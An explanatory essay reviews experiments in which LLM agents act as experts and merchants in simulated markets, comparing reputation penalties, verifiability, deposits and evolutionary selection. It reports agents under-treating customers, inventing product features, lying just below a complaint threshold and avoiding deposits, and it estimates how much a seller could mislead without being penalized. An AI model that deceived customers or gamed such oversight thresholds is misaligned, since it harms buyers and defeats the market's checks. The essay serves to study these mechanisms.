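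The human advantage may depend on experience. Erlei (2025, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*) ran the game for a single round and found that liability made human markets more efficient but verifiability did not.

### Goals that customers can see

The experts' goals mattered far more than the rules. Default and selfish experts under-treated at least 87% of big problems in every repeated market, while fair and joint-payoff experts never under-treated more than 13%. But a profit-seeking operator has little reason to give its expert a goal that promotes honesty unless doing so attracts customers.

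In another part of Erlei's experiment, people acting as experts could hand their decisions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, and choose its goal. Many chose to maximise the combined payoff. When human customers could see these goals, experts with considerate agents won business from both experts with selfish agents and experts who made their own decisions. They lost this advantage when the goals were hidden.

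In this experiment, honest agents took sales from dishonest ones, but the customers were people and the displayed goals were guaranteed to be real. In an open market, an expert could display one goal and give its agent another. Attestation could expose the mismatch if the hash covered the agent's private instructions, but GPT-5.1 customers that look only at prices might still ignore the information.

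### A penalty based on complaints

A marketplace usually can't check every treatment or product claim, but it can count complaints. Yang and colleagues based their reputation rule on these counts and tested it on merchants selling products from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. The merchants ran on four models, all now old, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini.

In one test, Yang and colleagues told merchants to list only attributes their product genuinely had, but 63% to 80% of the claims the merchants added were still unsupported. (The paper sometimes describes these figures as shares of listings, but defines the measure as a share of added claims.) The researchers also told some merchants that their only objective was to beat competitors, and told others to ignore generic disclaimers. A model might have taken either instruction to override the request for honesty.

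Honest merchants were at a disadvantage, because the buyer models strongly preferred listings with invented features.

Yang and colleagues call their rule CARP, for Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty. A merchant's reputation, r, runs from 0 to 1, and buyers see it as a rating of up to five stars. Each round, the marketplace subtracts this penalty:

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the share of customers who complain, and τ is an allowance for mistaken complaints. The overall strength of the penalty is c, and λ makes it harsher for sellers with good reputations. Reputation recovers a little each round, and sellers with lower reputations reach fewer buyers.

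In the main simulations, 5% of satisfied customers complain by mistake, the allowance τ is about 7.5%, and λ is about 3.6. If c is 1, an honest seller with a complaint rate of 5% receives no penalty. A seller with a rate of 20% exceeds the allowance by 0.125. If its reputation was perfect, it falls by 4.6 × 0.125 = 0.575, from five stars to about two.

The rule treats highly rated sellers more harshly to make up for missing complaints. Yang and colleagues assume that customers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so a lie draws fewer complaints. Setting λ to 3.6 implies that a misled customer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about a top-rated one. A marketplace can't measure this ratio from complaints alone, because it doesn't know which customers were misled.

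Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP. Under five other active penalties they kept 89% to 96%, with the lowest figure under CARP without its allowance. Small sellers might do worse, though. An honest seller with 20 customers has about a 26% chance of getting at least two mistaken complaints, a complaint rate of 10% or more. An honest seller with 1,000 customers would be very unlikely to have a rate above 7.5%. A marketplace could wait for enough sales before judging a small seller, but a dishonest seller could cheat in the meantime.

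### Losing sales without becoming honest

CARP protected buyers even when merchants kept lying, because a merchant with a poor rating reached fewer of them. To find out whether the penalty also changed what merchants wrote, Yang and colleagues compared four groups:

| Group | Complaints lower reputation | Note to the merchant |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | Neutral note about organisation and wording |
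| C | Yes | Neutral note about organisation and wording |
| D | Yes | Note about the loss of reputation and sales |

The neutral notes arrived in the same rounds as group D's notes about losses. The neutral note alone raised or lowered the rate of invention by at most 4 percentage points. Adding the penalty, which was the difference between groups B and C, barely changed the rate, and the penalized merchants kept lying even though it lost them sales.

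Invention fell only in group D, whose note is called SPARC (Self-Penalty-Aware Reflective Correction). When the note stayed in the merchant's memory, the rate of invention was 57 and 62 percentage points lower than in group B for the two models that had invented most, and 17 and 34 points lower for the other two.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, but the merchants may simply have been following instructions. The note tells the merchant that its last change is hurting it and ends with "Reverse that specific change this round." It doesn't mention honesty, but a merchant that had just added false claims would remove them by obeying. No group received this note without a real loss, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the instruction.

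Telling merchants about the penalty in general terms worked much less well than SPARC. In another test, every prompt included a warning that unsupported claims lead to complaints, a worse reputation and fewer sales. Merchants often said they were correcting a costly mistake, but about half the claims they added were still invented. With SPARC, the share was 6% to 31%, depending on the model.

A marketplace can impose a penalty on every seller, but it can't make an operator put a helpful reminder in its agent's private instructions. Operators would have a reason to add one if it increased profits, but they might equally tell their agents to look for false claims that customers don't complain about.

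### Gaming the complaint allowance

A seller that knows about the allowance can try to lie just enough to stay below it. Yang and colleagues told merchants to do this without giving them the exact limit. The merchants badly misjudged the limit. They fabricated 47% to 77% of the claims they added, and their reputations collapsed. Under CARP they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers, compared with 52% to 71% under a rule that acted only after excess complaints had built up.

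Yang and colleagues estimate that a seller that calculated perfectly could mislead 2.3% of buyers under normal conditions and escape the penalty. That share rises to 8.8% if only 30% of misled buyers complain, and to 12.5% if mistaken complaints become four times as common.

These estimates may be too low for trusted sellers, because the formula behind them assumes that misled customers are equally likely to complain whatever the seller's reputation. If misled customers of a top-rated seller are 4.6 times less likely to complain, at most 22% of them will. If 5% of its other customers complain by mistake, such a seller could mislead about 15% of its customers before its complaint rate reached the 7.5% allowance. The harsher penalty wouldn't help, because it applies only above that allowance.

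The scheme fails completely if misled customers complain 7.5% of the time or less, because a seller can then mislead every customer and stay within the allowance. If 20% of satisfied customers complain by mistake, the allowance rises to 30%, and the scheme fails unless misled customers complain more often than that.

Complaint-based penalties work better against some frauds than others. In the market for expert services, customers could complain about under-treatment because they still had the problem. They would rarely complain about being over-treated, so such a penalty might push experts towards over-treatment.

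### Deposits that sellers may not have lost

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* simulated a market of ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o. An honest sale of a good product earned the seller $4, while selling a poor product as good earned $6. A seller could back its claim with a warrant, a voluntary $8 deposit that it would lose if the buyer successfully challenged the claim. Lying under a warrant would therefore pay less than an honest sale if buyers challenged more than one in four false claims.

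Without economic pressure on sellers, deposits cut false sales from about 46 in 357 to 14 in 462. Sellers' total profit rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. Liars lost no sales in either market, because buyers could afford everything on offer and bought it all.

The remaining liars don't seem to have lost any deposits either. The 14 false sales earned $84 in total, or $6 each, and the buyers' total includes no compensation. Unless the figures leave out successful challenges, the liars probably avoided the penalty by not attaching deposits to their false claims. Sellers as a group did lie less often when deposits were available, and the description of the penalty in their prompts may by itself have discouraged lying.

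Money can't explain all the honesty in this market. Without deposits, a seller could earn $54 a round by selling nine poor products as good, and $16 by selling four good ones. Sellers seldom took full advantage of this, so a market of more profit-driven agents might respond differently. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) also found, in an earlier experiment with 250 people, that staking money on claims limited agents' deception.

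### What happens when successful agents are copied?

In the expert-service and CARP studies, agents cannot go out of business, new agents cannot enter, and operators cannot copy the most successful agents. Erlei and Meub's repeated markets lasted 16 rounds, and Yang and colleagues' lasted five or six. Both studies show how a fixed set of agents behaves, but not which agents would remain after many generations.

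*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market where agents could fail and be copied, but the market had no lying, buyers or verification. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, differing only in their instructions, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. When an agent ran out of money, an altered copy of one of the five most profitable agents replaced it.

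Agents earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right more than 80% of the time to make money. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another version, wrong answers cost nothing but agents paid for each token they wrote. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because instructions to answer without showing any working saved money. When agents were replaced at random, accuracy rose to 67%, so rewriting the instructions may explain part of the improvement in the first version.

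The agents didn't know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so none of them could respond to an incentive. Selection still changed the population. CARP might therefore make a market more honest in the long run, even if individual merchants ignored it, if liars lost enough sales for operators to stop using them. But invented features also attract buyers, and five or six rounds are too few to show which effect would be stronger.

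Erlei and Meub's results give a rough idea of which experts operators would copy. The table shows an expert's average income per round, first when customers couldn't recognise experts and then when they could.

| Experts | No rule | Verifiable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.04 / 2.17 | 0.69 / 0.87 |
| Selfish | 1.31 / 1.57 | 0.54 / 0.85 |
| Fair | −0.01 / 0.93 | 0.85 / 1.15 |
| Joint-payoff | −0.82 / −1.06 | 0.31 / 0.37 |

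Without a rule, the experts that cheated most earned more than the honest ones. When treatment was verifiable, fair experts earned the most, so an operator comparing earnings would copy them. This is the best sign in either study that verification can make honesty profitable.

However, each market contained only one kind of expert, so fair experts never competed with cheats. With verifiable treatment and no recognition, customers paid fair experts 5.80 on average and default experts 2.70. In a mixed market, customers that looked only at prices would probably choose the default experts, and the fair ones would earn nothing.
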